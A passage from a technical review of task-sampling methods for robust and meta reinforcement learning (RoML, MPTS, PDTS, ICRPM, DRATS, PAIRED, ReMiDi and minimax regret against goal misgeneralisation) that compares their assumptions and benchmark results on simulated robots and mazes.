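| 2 | 0.74 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 4% |

The last task has a weight of 0.16 because the sampler now produces such heavy rain about six times as often as the original distribution does. It makes up a fifth of the batch but only 4% of the weight, so the worst 10% under the original distribution must also include the task with rainfall 3. RoML refits the sampler to these two tasks, and its new mean is

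$$\frac{0.45 \times 3 + 0.16 \times 5}{0.45 + 0.16} \approx 3.5.$$

This is close to the correct value. Under the original distribution, the wettest 10% of tasks have rainfall above 2.3, with an average of 3.3. Without the weights, the sampler would keep moving towards heavier rain at every update, even after reaching the tail.

The quantile $\beta$ matters early in training. With $\alpha = 0.01$, most small batches contain no tail task, so RoML starts with the worst 5% or 20% of each batch and moves towards the tail in stages. The share $\nu$ keeps every task in the training data. Corrado and colleagues tested a sampler with no such protection. It abruptly shifted sampling away from a robot-arm task once the agent had solved it. Performance on three of the tasks then collapsed, and the agent had to keep relearning them.

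RoML does not achieve the full saving in Proposition 1, because an exponential distribution can't exclude light rain. In the example, even the best fit draws only half its tasks from the tail, five times as many as before. The training step also gives every rollout equal weight, so the policy in effect maximises its mean return over the sampler's mix of tasks, which only approximates CVaR.

RoML chooses its tasks before running them and trains on every rollout, so it avoids the bias that CVaR-ML has when it runs each task only once. Unlucky rollouts can still skew the sampler's choice of tasks, but they are equally common across the task space unless the tasks themselves differ.

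### A bridge in the rain

Greenberg and colleagues first tested RoML in a small grid world named Khazad Dum, where an agent has to reach a target quickly without falling into an abyss. The short route crosses an exposed bridge, where rain adds random errors to the agent's movements and also damages it directly. A longer route is sheltered. Each task has its own rainfall, drawn from an exponential distribution. The agent isn't told the rainfall, but it gets four episodes of 32 steps in each task to learn about it from experience.

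The baseline was VariBAD, a meta-reinforcement learning algorithm that summarises the agent's experience as a belief about its current task. Greenberg and colleagues added CVaR-ML and RoML to it with $\alpha = 0.01$ and trained each version 30 times. Unmodified VariBAD learned to try the bridge and risk occasional falls. Both modified versions took the long way round and had a higher average return on the worst 1% of tasks. RoML learned much faster than CVaR-ML, as Proposition 1 suggests, and its mean return over all tasks was competitive with VariBAD's.

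The sampler was active mainly in the first half of training. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bridge, its returns no longer depended on the rain, so the sampler had no hard tasks left to find and drifted back towards the original distribution.

This is an easy test for RoML because only one number varies between tasks, all the hard tasks are at one end of its range, and the sampler's distribution comes from the same family as the true one. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the best exponential sampler would draw about 44% of its tasks from the wettest 1%.

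### Simulated robots

The harder tests used twelve sets of tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A simulated cheetah, humanoid or four-legged ant faced different goals, body masses, or combinations of mass, head size and damping. In three further sets, ten randomly chosen physical properties of the cheetah varied at once. Greenberg and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.05$, trained each method 30 times and tested it on 1,000 tasks. They added RoML to VariBAD on all twelve sets and to PEARL, another meta-reinforcement learning algorithm, on the six cheetah sets. RoML used the settings that its baseline's designers had chosen, which makes the comparison a fairly strict test of RoML.

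The table gives the mean return on the worst 5% of tasks for the cheetah.

| What varies | CVaR-ML | VariBAD | RoML on VariBAD | PEARL | RoML on PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target velocity | −897 | −202 | −184 | −1,156 | −1,089 |
| Mass | 38 | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,115 | 1,186 |
| Mass, head size, damping | 76 | 835 | 935 | 800 | 808 |
| Ten properties (a) | 120 | 1,126 | 1,227 | 1,140 | 1,141 |
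| Ten properties (b) | 141 | 1,536 | 1,697 | 1,623 | 1,657 |
| Ten properties (c) | 81 | 988 | 999 | 1,016 | 1,024 |

RoML had a higher CVaR than its baseline in all 18 comparisons, but some of the gains are too small to be meaningful because they are smaller than the reported spread between training runs. PEARL's CVaR rose from 1,140 to 1,141, with a spread of around 30, and VariBAD's rose from 1,365 to 1,368 on the ant with varying mass, head size and damping, with a spread of 4. The gains on the cheetah with varying mass (17%) and the humanoid with varying mass (from 1,283 to 1,378) are much more convincing. The humanoid learned to manage a heavy body by leaning forward, so that gravity helped pull it along.

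The mean return over all tasks rose in only 5 of the 18 comparisons. The worst trade-off was for PEARL on the cheetah with varying mass, head size and damping, where RoML raised the CVaR by 8 points but lowered the mean by 218.

Greenberg and colleagues also replaced RoML's sampler with a simpler one, which drew the first 100 tasks from the original distribution and then drew only the five with the lowest returns. On the second ten-property set, its CVaR was 1,340, compared with 1,536 for VariBAD and 1,697 for RoML. Training on hard tasks is therefore not enough. Five tasks are very few, and returns at the start of training may be a poor predictor of which tasks will be hard later. Greenberg and colleagues found that in some environments, tasks differed in difficulty only after the agent had learned a basic policy.

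#### Why CVaR-ML failed

Despite the guarantee in Theorem 1, CVaR-ML learned almost nothing on any of the cheetah sets. With varying mass, it averaged 113 over all tasks, while VariBAD averaged 1,558. More training did not help, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the failure.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the small number of tasks left in each batch may explain CVaR-ML's poor performance. Another likely cause is how it selects rollouts. With one rollout per task, CVaR-ML kept only the worst rollouts, as EPOpt does, but it didn't first train on all of them for a period, as EPOpt does. RoML hardly needs this initial period because its sampler starts from the original distribution and it never discards a good rollout.

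### What RoML assumes about tasks

RoML works only if the user can choose the training tasks. This is normally possible in a simulator and sometimes elsewhere. For example, a company training a driving system can choose the roads and times of day. RoML also needs a formula for the original task distribution, because the weights depend on it.

The most restrictive assumption is that hard tasks lie close together. For the robots' masses, Greenberg and colleagues used the family of distributions $\text{Beta}(2\phi,\, 2-2\phi)$ over a range rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At $\phi = 0.5$ every value is equally likely, and moving $\phi$ up or down makes values near one end more likely. If a robot fails equally often when it is very light and when it is very heavy, fitting this family to the hard tasks leaves $\phi$ at 0.5, so RoML would keep sampling uniformly and do no better than ordinary training.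 When several properties vary, the sampler draws each one independently, so it can't single out values that are hard only in combination.

This simplicity also lets the sampler generalise from a single batch to tasks it has never drawn. In a test on sine curves with varying amplitude, frequency and phase, it immediately shifted towards large amplitudes and moderately higher frequencies. It did not shift the phase, which has no effect on difficulty.

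RoML is less suitable when tasks have no natural order. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of image classification, where each task is a different set of classes. Fifty unrelated tasks for a robot arm would raise the same problem, although with so few tasks an algorithm can keep a separate weight for each, as TR-MAML does.

### Predicting difficulty with a neural network

Model Predictive Task Sampling (MPTS) replaces RoML's simple family of distributions with a small neural network that predicts the policy's loss on any task. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, describe the method, which they first released in 2025. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the return. Each round of training has four steps:

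1. Update the predictor with the tasks and losses from the latest batch.
2. Draw a large pool of candidate tasks and predict the loss on each, without running the policy.
3. Score each candidate, and select the $B$ tasks with the highest scores.
4. Train the policy on these tasks, and save the measured losses for the next update of the predictor.

The score is

$$\gamma_0\, m(z) + \gamma_1\, \sigma(z),$$

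where $m(z)$ is the predicted loss on task $z$, $\sigma(z)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and the coefficients $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ set the balance between them. The predictor is a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that compresses its input into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers. Here the input is the latest batch of tasks and losses. Each random draw from this distribution leads to a slightly different prediction, and $\sigma$ measures how much the predictions disagree. They tend to disagree about tasks unlike those in recent batches, so the second term sends the policy to neglected parts of the task space.

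To train on exactly the worst 10% of tasks, an algorithm must run the policy in $10B$ tasks and discard $9B$ of them. MPTS runs the policy only in the $B$ tasks it trains on. RoML and training on the mean also use no more than $B$ tasks, so MPTS saves rollouts only compared with exact selection.

Unlike RoML, MPTS can represent several separate groups of hard tasks, and it only needs a way to sample candidate tasks, not a formula for their distribution. However, it introduces a further bias. Wang and colleagues prove that training still converges under certain conditions, including a small enough learning rate, but acknowledge that it may converge to a different policy than exact CVaR training would.

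#### How good the predictions are

The correlation between predicted and measured losses ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 on a sine-curve problem and stayed near 0.4 on ErgoReacher, a simulated robot arm. On LunarLander, a game in which the spacecraft's engine strength varies between tasks, it rose above 0.6 and later settled around 0.3. These figures probably understate how well the predictor separates hard tasks from easy ones, because Wang and colleagues calculated them only for the selected tasks, all of which had high scores.

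Even such rough predictions can be useful. In Wang and colleagues' meta-reinforcement learning tests, MPTS had the highest return on the worst 10% of tasks in most sets. On a walking robot, DRM, an exact method, took 35% longer than training on the mean, even though it evaluated only twice as many tasks as it trained on. MPTS avoided most of that extra time.

### Keeping the selected tasks varied

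MPTS can search a large pool of tasks with very little computation, but a large pool can make training worse. Suppose difficulty rises steadily as a task parameter goes from 0 to 1, and each batch has ten tasks. The ten hardest from a pool of 20 cover roughly the top half of the range. From a pool of 640, they all lie in the top 1.6%, so the policy trains on ten nearly identical tasks and gets no practice on the rest of the range.

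In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if difficulty has a single peak, a large enough pool makes it almost certain that the whole batch will lie close to that peak. In their experiments on a walking robot with varying target velocities, MPTS's performance collapsed when the pool was eight times the size of the batch.

Their method, Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling (PDTS), scores whole batches instead of individual tasks. It looks for the batch that maximises

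$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} \hat{\ell}_i + \gamma \sum_{i,j} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{\ell}_i$ is the predicted loss on task $z_i$ and the second sum rewards batches whose tasks are far apart. Finding the best batch exactly is computationally intractable, so PDTS uses an approximate search. It also drops the separate uncertainty term. A single random draw from the predictor supplies all the predicted losses, so an uncertain task will sometimes score high by chance. This saves computation and removes the need to balance $\gamma_0$ against $\gamma_1$. With these changes, Qu and colleagues could use pools 64 times as large as the batch.

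Squared distance is an odd measure of variety because it favours the extremes. For ten tasks on a line from 0 to 1, the squared distances between all pairs add up to 25 if five tasks are at each end, but only about 10 if the tasks are evenly spaced. Favouring the extremes may help when hard tasks are at the edges of the range, as they often are in these tests. Qu and colleagues say that PDTS approaches worst-case optimisation as the pool grows, but the batch no longer corresponds to any chosen share $\alpha$ of tasks. The user has to set $\gamma$ instead, and its effect depends on the units of both the losses and the task parameters.

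Qu and colleagues compared the samplers on two of the cheetah sets from Greenberg and colleagues, with PEARL as the underlying algorithm. The table gives the mean return on the worst 5% of tasks over seven training runs, with standard errors.

| What varies | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, head size, damping | 847 ± 42 | 855 ± 35 | 945 ± 26 | 993 ± 26 |
| Mass | 1,118 ± 51 | 1,197 ± 59 | 1,209 ± 45 | 1,296 ± 41 |

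The results for PEARL and RoML are close to those Greenberg and colleagues reported. When three properties vary, PDTS clearly outperforms RoML, perhaps because its predictor can represent combinations of properties. When only mass varies, PDTS's lead is less certain, and MPTS and RoML are practically tied.

Training more often on hard tasks sometimes made average performance improve faster too. PDTS matched the best mean return of ordinary training in 2.4 times fewer steps on a robot arm that pushes objects, and in 1.3 times fewer on LunarLander. Qu and colleagues also tested PDTS on two robots that act from camera images, where running extra tasks is especially demanding, and it had the best success rate on the worst half of tasks for both.

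MPTS and PDTS both need a set of numerical parameters to describe each task, and both depend on difficulty changing smoothly with those parameters. If two tasks with almost the same parameters can differ greatly in difficulty, the predictor has little to learn from.

### Predicting one update ahead

A predictor trained on the latest losses describes the policy as it was before its most recent update. ICRPM, an October 2026 successor to MPTS, tries to predict the policy's losses after the update. Wen and colleagues train it on pairs of consecutive batches to predict the losses in the second batch from the tasks and losses in the first. To choose tasks, they give it the latest batch, and it predicts the losses one step ahead. Each update to the predictor also reuses the last three pairs, with less weight on older ones, because a single batch contains few examples.

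Wen and colleagues show that looking ahead makes the upper bound on the error from out-of-date losses proportional to $\eta^2$ instead of $\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the network doesn't fully learn how losses change from one update to the next, this adds further error.

The table gives mean returns on the worst 10% of tasks over ten training runs. Exact selection refers to DRM, which runs the policy in every candidate task.

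| | Training on the mean | Exact selection | MPTS | ICRPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, target velocity | −209.9 | −195.5 | −184.0 | −180.2 |
| Walker, target velocity | −34.2 | −26.0 | −27.9 | −1.5 |
| Reacher, target position | −31.1 | −26.5 | −33.2 | −27.8 |
| LunarLander | 185.5 | 96.8 | 251.8 | 265.8 |
| ErgoReacher | 70.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 78.3 |

ICRPM beat MPTS on all five sets, but the evidence is clear only on LunarLander, where the standard errors were just 2 and 4 points. On the walker, the 26-point gap is not much larger than its uncertainty, because MPTS's results varied widely between runs. These results are also less favourable to MPTS than those in its original paper, which reports gains of over 20% on the worst tasks in every meta-reinforcement learning set. On one of those three sets, MPTS did slightly worse here than training on the mean, though the difference is well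 within the noise.

Further tests on LunarLander suggest that looking ahead accounts for most of the improvement. ICRPM still beat MPTS when it used a simpler network, and MPTS still trailed ICRPM when given the same three-batch history. ICRPM also did better than PDTS there, whether or not it included a bonus for varied batches. On the walker, training with ICRPM took 8% longer than training on the average objective, while exact selection took 34% longer.

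Wen and colleagues also used ICRPM to choose arithmetic puzzles for training a language model with four billion parameters. Mean accuracy on two test sets was 65.4%, compared with 62.5% when puzzles were sampled uniformly. The sampler targeted puzzles that the model would solve about half the time, not the hardest ones, so the gain is evidence for the predictor but not for training on the hardest tasks.

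### Unsolvable tasks and unsolved ones

Exact selection did far worse on LunarLander than training on the mean, even on the hard tasks it was meant to improve. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure and suggest that selecting the worst tasks can mean training too often on unsolvable ones. That is unlikely to be the main reason here, because a policy can do well on nearly all of the tasks. MPTS and ICRPM averaged 252 and 266 on their worst 10%. Exact selection may instead have concentrated on tasks that the policy could not yet learn.

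If some tasks were unsolvable, all the samplers in this section could waste training on them, because they judge difficulty by return or loss alone. The uncertainty term in MPTS and the distance term in PDTS shift some training to other tasks, but neither lowers the estimated difficulty of an impossible task. In the ten-task example, the samplers would still choose the tenth task most often even after the policy scored 40 on it, the highest score possible.

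## Measuring shortfall from what each task allows

A low return may mean that training has neglected a task, or that the task allows nothing better. One way to tell these cases apart is to compare a policy's return with the best return possible on the same task. The difference is the policy's *regret*:

$$\text{Regret}_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi).$$

If every policy scores zero on an impossible task, every policy also has zero regret there, so the task no longer affects the choice between them. Since the best achievable value is usually unknown, some methods use a reference return $J_i^{\text{ref}}$ instead, which the user sets or the algorithm estimates. The *return gap* is the shortfall from this reference, or zero once the policy has reached it:

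$$g_i(\pi) = \max\{J_i^{\text{ref}} - V_i(\pi),\ 0\}.$$

When the reference is the best achievable value, the gap equals the regret. The ten-task example then gives these gaps:

| | Each of tasks 1–8 | Task 9 | Task 10 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Policy B | 15 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Policy C | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Minimising the largest gap selects B, whereas the worst-task objective selects C. C does as well as possible on the tenth task but falls 60 points short on each of the others.

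This result depends on having a separate reference for each task. With a reference of 100 for all ten, the largest gaps would be 100, 70 and 60, and C would again rank first. Minimising the largest gap from a common reference is equivalent to the worst-task objective. Using regret also doesn't change how policies rank under the average objective, because subtracting each task's best value lowers every policy's mean by the same 94 points.

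### From target returns to sampling probabilities

Corrado and colleagues use return gaps to decide how often to practise each task. Their algorithm is called DRATS (distributionally robust adaptive task sampling). It starts from a feasibility problem, which is to find a policy that reaches the reference return on every task. If no policy can, because the network is too small or the tasks conflict, the aim is to spread the shortfall as evenly as possible. This means minimising the largest gap, which has the same adversary form as the worst-task objective:

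$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ g_i(\pi) = \min_\pi\ \max_q\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\, g_i(\pi).$$

In DRATS, $q_i$ is the probability of practising task $i$. The strict solution would spend all practice on the task with the largest gap, leaving no data to learn the other tasks or even to estimate their gaps. DRATS therefore penalises the KL divergence between $q$ and an equal mix $u$:

$$\max_q\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\, g_i(\pi) - \frac{1}{\eta} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, u).$$

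To solve this, set the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities add up to 1:

$$g_i - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log(k q_i) + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_i = \frac{e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta g_j}}.$$

This formula is the *softmax* of the gaps. A larger $\eta$ concentrates practice on the tasks with the largest gaps, and an $\eta$ near zero gives an equal mix. ERAM's weights have the same form but depend on returns instead of gaps.

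DRATS divides each gap by the difference between the reference and a random policy's return, so that tasks with different reward scales are comparable. It also gives every task a minimum sampling probability. On Meta-World's ten-task benchmark, Corrado and colleagues used $\eta = 8$ and a minimum of 2.5%. If a random policy scores zero in the ten-task example, these settings would give the tenth task 78% of the practice under policy A, 19% under B and only the minimum under C. A sampler based only on returns would treat all ten tasks alike under C, although the tenth can't improve and the others can.

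DRATS moves only part of the way to the new probabilities at each update. In small grid mazes, large steps were harmful when a batch contained no rollouts from a solved task, because the algorithm then recorded a return of zero for that task and shifted practice back to it.

DRATS could instead sample all tasks equally and multiply each task's updates by $q_i$, as TR-MAML does. The expected update is the same, but on the grid mazes this version learned more slowly than DRATS and even ordinary training. Harder tasks need more data for an accurate gradient. To reach the same accuracy on all four mazes, Corrado and colleagues needed data in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4. Reweighting scales up the hardest maze's noisy gradient without making it more accurate.

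### Where the reference returns come from

By default, DRATS uses the highest return observed so far as the reference. This fails if the agent has never done well on a task. For example, if the agent has only ever scored zero on the tenth task, the reference and the gap would both be zero, and DRATS would treat the task as impossible even if it had only been neglected.

When a task has a clear definition of success, DRATS avoids this by starting with an optimistic reference, the maximum reward per step times the maximum number of steps. On Meta-World this is $10 \times 500 = 5{,}000$ for every task. Once the agent succeeds more than half the time, DRATS switches to the highest observed return.

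The optimistic rule has the opposite problem when a task is impossible. The agent never reaches 50% success, so the reference stays at 5,000 and DRATS keeps sampling the task heavily. With a common reference, DRATS also behaves much like a worst-task method until the agent starts to solve tasks. Return gaps therefore deal with impossible tasks only if the references already reflect what is possible. Users can lower individual references by hand, as Corrado and colleagues suggest when tasks conflict.

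### What the convergence guarantee covers

Corrado and colleagues prove that, after enough updates $T$,

$$\max_i\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_i(\pi_t)\ \le\ \min_\pi\ \max_i\ g_i(\pi) + \epsilon,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at update $t$. The error $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as TR-MAML's with convex losses.

The left-hand side averages each task's gap over the whole of training, so the bound doesn't cover the final policy. In the earlier three-action example, with a reference of 3 in both tasks, training could cycle between actions 1 and 2. The average gap on each task would then be 1.5, the best possible, but every policy along the way would have a gap of 3 on one of the tasks.

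The theorem also assumes a *low-regret* learner. "Regret" here instead means the learner's total loss during training minus that of the best single policy for the same sequence of task mixes, and it may grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Online gradient descent has this property when losses are convex, but neural-network policies have non-convex losses. The proof also doesn't allow for noisy gap estimates or for references that change during training. The theorem therefore supports the design of the algorithm but doesn't guarantee the worst-task return of a trained network.

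### Results for DRATS

The six-body and Meta-World experiments compared DRATS with equal sampling and three adaptive samplers. The first adaptive sampler favoured tasks whose returns were changing fastest, the second favoured tasks with large errors in predicted returns, and the third, "Hard First", selected the unsolved tasks with the lowest returns.

DRATS had the highest average return on all three benchmarks. On the six bodies, it solved Ant by practising it more, and it was the only sampler to solve both Ant and Humanoid. The sampler that favoured tasks with fast-changing returns gave Humanoid too little practice because progress there was slow, even though the task was far from solved.

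On Meta-World's ten-task benchmark, most of the difference came from three tasks: picking and placing an object, pushing one, and inserting a peg. After 6 million steps, DRATS already had higher returns on these tasks than equal sampling had by the end of training. On the fifty-task version, DRATS gave hard tasks such as disassembly two to three times as much practice as the other samplers and achieved much higher returns on them.

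DRATS also had higher worst-task returns. The paper plots each task's final return, sorted from highest to lowest, but gives no figures for the worst task, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely. In these plots, DRATS's higher average came from its weakest tasks rather than further gains on easy ones.

This comparison may be unfair to Hard First, the sampler from the previous section whose agent had to keep relearning solved tasks. Its designers built it for algorithms that store old data and keep learning from it. Corrado and colleagues used an algorithm that discards old data, so a task soon disappeared from training once Hard First stopped sampling it. However, they let forgotten tasks return to the active set, and they chose the thresholds for "solved" to help Hard First perform as well as possible.

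These experiments are stronger evidence for giving hard tasks extra practice than for measuring shortfall. On Meta-World, all tasks start with the same reference, so ranking them by largest gap or by lowest return gives much the same order. The six bodies are a clearer case for gaps, because Swimmer counted as solved at a return of 90 and Humanoid at 5,000. A sampler that favoured low returns would keep practising Swimmer after solving it. But Corrado and colleagues did not test a version of DRATS that used returns instead of gaps, and none of the benchmarks was designed to include impossible tasks.

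### Building tasks that maximise regret

Some researchers let an adversary build new tasks instead of choosing from a list, an approach called *unsupervised environment design*. In a typical experiment, the adversary places the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point in a maze. If the adversary is rewarded for minimizing the agent's return, it can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing.

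Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, reward the adversary for regret instead. Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the *antagonist*, alongside the main agent, the *protagonist*. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times, and PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
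3. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero and so does the adversary. The adversary scores highest with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Faster solutions earn more, so the adversary is rewarded for choosing the easiest such maze, and the mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

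Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable task, provided that tasks have clear success and failure and two conditions hold. First, the lowest return for success must exceed the highest return for failure by more than returns vary within either group. Second, some policy must succeed on every solvable task. That policy's regret is never larger than the variation within a group, whereas a policy that fails on a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap between the groups. The worst-task objective does not guarantee success on the solvable tasks if even one task is impossible.

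PAIRED finds a policy that minimizes maximum regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge.

They tested the trained agents on mazes designed by hand, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Success rate | PAIRED | Return-minimising adversary | Random mazes |
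|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

These are only two mazes, and PAIRED still failed on most attempts. A test on a simulated hopping robot shows the impossible-task problem more directly. The adversary could push on the robot's joints, and a limit on its strength kept the task feasible for the first 300 training iterations. Once the limit was gone, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable.

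### Why regret is hard to estimate

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If neither agent can solve a difficult maze, the estimated regret is zero, as it would be for an impossible maze.

Later methods replaced the antagonist with simpler scores. *Prioritised level replay* (PLR) saves high-scoring tasks and trains on them again. ACCEL also edits them to create new ones. One common score is the highest return observed on the task minus the agent's predicted return. Another, *positive value loss*, averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's predictions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls positive value loss significantly biased because it depends on the current policy, which may be far from optimal.

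*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested both scores on a simulated robot that steers towards a goal using distance readings. The test used 2,500 maps, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Neither score reliably identified the maps that the agent solved only sometimes. The first rose slightly with the success rate, and the second was so noisy that it was often high for maps the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicted returns poorly because it could see so little of each map.

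They then trained on a measure close to true regret, $1 - p$, where $p$ is the success rate, using only maps they knew were solvable. This worked well, but the same score did poorly when they applied it to all maps, because it favoured the unsolvable ones. So the difficulty is in estimating what is possible, rather than in training on high-regret tasks.

Sampling for Learnability scores each task by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score peaks at 0.25 for tasks the agent solves half the time and falls to zero for tasks it always or never solves. Half of each training batch comes from high-scoring tasks and half from random ones.

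Rutherford and colleagues measured robustness by finding each agent's worst maps among 10,000 solvable ones, then testing the agent on those maps again so that bad luck in the first test didn't count against it. This is CVaR over tasks, with success rate as the return. All methods had similar average success on single-robot navigation, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst maps, and only the near-true regret score matched it. Its score, $p(1-p)$, is the same for an impossible task as for a solvable one that the agent has never solved. The score also only works for tasks with two outcomes, and estimating $p$ takes many extra rollouts.

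*TRACED* (2025) refines the regret estimate by adding a term for errors in predicting what happens next in the environment. It proves that this gives a tighter bound on the estimate's error, although the part of the bound that remains may be large. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimates still fail to identify challenging tasks. Its proposed replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage, outperformed those estimates in the paper's experiments.

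### Learning which tasks are possible

Another approach is to learn which tasks are possible and apply the worst-task objective only to those. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) does this for safety problems, such as driving without a collision, where a rollout either stays safe or fails. If nothing in the environment is random, a single safe rollout proves that a task is possible, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is impossible, because a better policy might have succeeded.

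Feasibility-Guided Exploration trains a classifier to predict whether a task is possible, using two sources of data. One is a permanent list of tasks that some earlier policy has solved, all labelled possible. The other is the current policy's results, which include failures on possible tasks. If 80% of the data comes from the list and a solved task is equally common in both sources, then 80% of that task's labels say it is possible even when the current policy always fails on it. An impossible task never gets that label, so a cutoff between zero and 80% separates solved tasks from impossible ones.

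The policy then trains on three groups of tasks: some from the original distribution, some that the classifier predicts are impossible, and some that are known to be possible but that the policy is likely to fail. The policy still trains on some impossible tasks because the method can't distinguish them from tasks that no policy has solved yet. But the method limits the worst-case search to tasks that seem possible.

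So and colleagues report that, from difficult starting conditions in simulated control problems, their policies stayed safe in over 50% more cases than those of the best existing method. In one problem, a hopping robot had to recover from a gap between two platforms. Once the robot could handle everything else, about a third of its practice went to the gap, and it eventually learned to recover. PAIRED, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability all concentrated less on the gap. The evaluation counted a task as possible only if at least one method had solved it, so tasks that no method solved did not lower any method's score. So and colleagues' method does not extend easily to random environments, where one safe rollout may be luck.

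### When the largest regret can't be reduced

Even with perfect estimates, training on the tasks with the highest regret can neglect other tasks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this *regret stagnation*.

In one example, an agent in a T-shaped maze must turn left or right but can't see which side the goal is on. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong side. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average, while a policy that always chose the correct side would earn 1. The agent therefore has a regret of 1 that no training can remove. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so an agent that never solves any has a regret of at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will always choose T-mazes, so the agent gets no practice on ordinary ones.

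The worst-task objective has the same weakness. Regret removes the problem for tasks that are impossible for every policy, but the problem remains when each task is easy on its own and the policy can't tell which one it faces. This case matters most in meta-reinforcement learning.

Beukman and colleagues solve this by minimising the largest regret in stages. After the first stage, they fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the highest-regret tasks. They then minimise the largest regret over the remaining tasks, changing only what the agent does in other situations, and repeat. In the example, the agent keeps guessing in T-mazes and learns to solve ordinary mazes, which look different. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage keeps the original limit on regret and never raises the largest regret among the remaining tasks.

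They tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, in a game with 64 levers. Only one lever is correct, and the agent sometimes sees which. Rewards are 1 or −1 when the answer is visible and ten times as large when it is hidden. Regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible, but guessing when it is hidden has a regret of about 19.7. PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on hidden answers and failed even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi chose correctly every time the answer was visible and did as well as PLR when it was hidden.

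In a second test, some tasks required a simulated robot to walk forward, while others rewarded an arbitrary action that the agent could not know. The table gives the average return on the walking tasks over ten training runs.

| | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the highest regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Training on the lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
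| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have regret that training can't remove. They say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every task and partly because the regret estimates are inaccurate. ReMiDi also requires knowledge of which situations can arise in each task, and this may be impractical outside small environments.

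### Rare tasks and the wrong goal

Failure on rare tasks can also mean that a policy has learned the wrong goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy remains capable in new situations but pursues a proxy for the goal its designers intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

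Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in the other 1%. The mean return of a mouse that always goes to the corner is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best mean, it may produce this mouse, which will fail in most mazes if the cheese is usually elsewhere after training.

But its regret is large in the rare mazes, so an adversary that maximises regret will choose them. The proof covers policies that can see the whole task. One policy can then be optimal on every task, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\epsilon$ of zero has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ on each task, and therefore in any mix of tasks.

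Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising the lowest return across tasks can produce goal misgeneralisation when some tasks allow only low returns. Those tasks determine the objective's value, so a policy can pursue the proxy goal on other tasks without lowering that value.

#### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared PLR and ACCEL with ordinary training on random mazes in three grid worlds. In the first, the proxy goal was the corner. In the second, it was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the proxy goal was to collect keys. Training mazes in this world usually had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but the test mazes had ten keys and three chests.

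The share of training mazes in which the proxy and the true goal required different behaviour ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Agents given ordinary training learned the true goal only when this share was about 10% in the corner and key worlds, or 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. When ACCEL used exact regret, which a path-finding algorithm calculated for each maze, it was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero.

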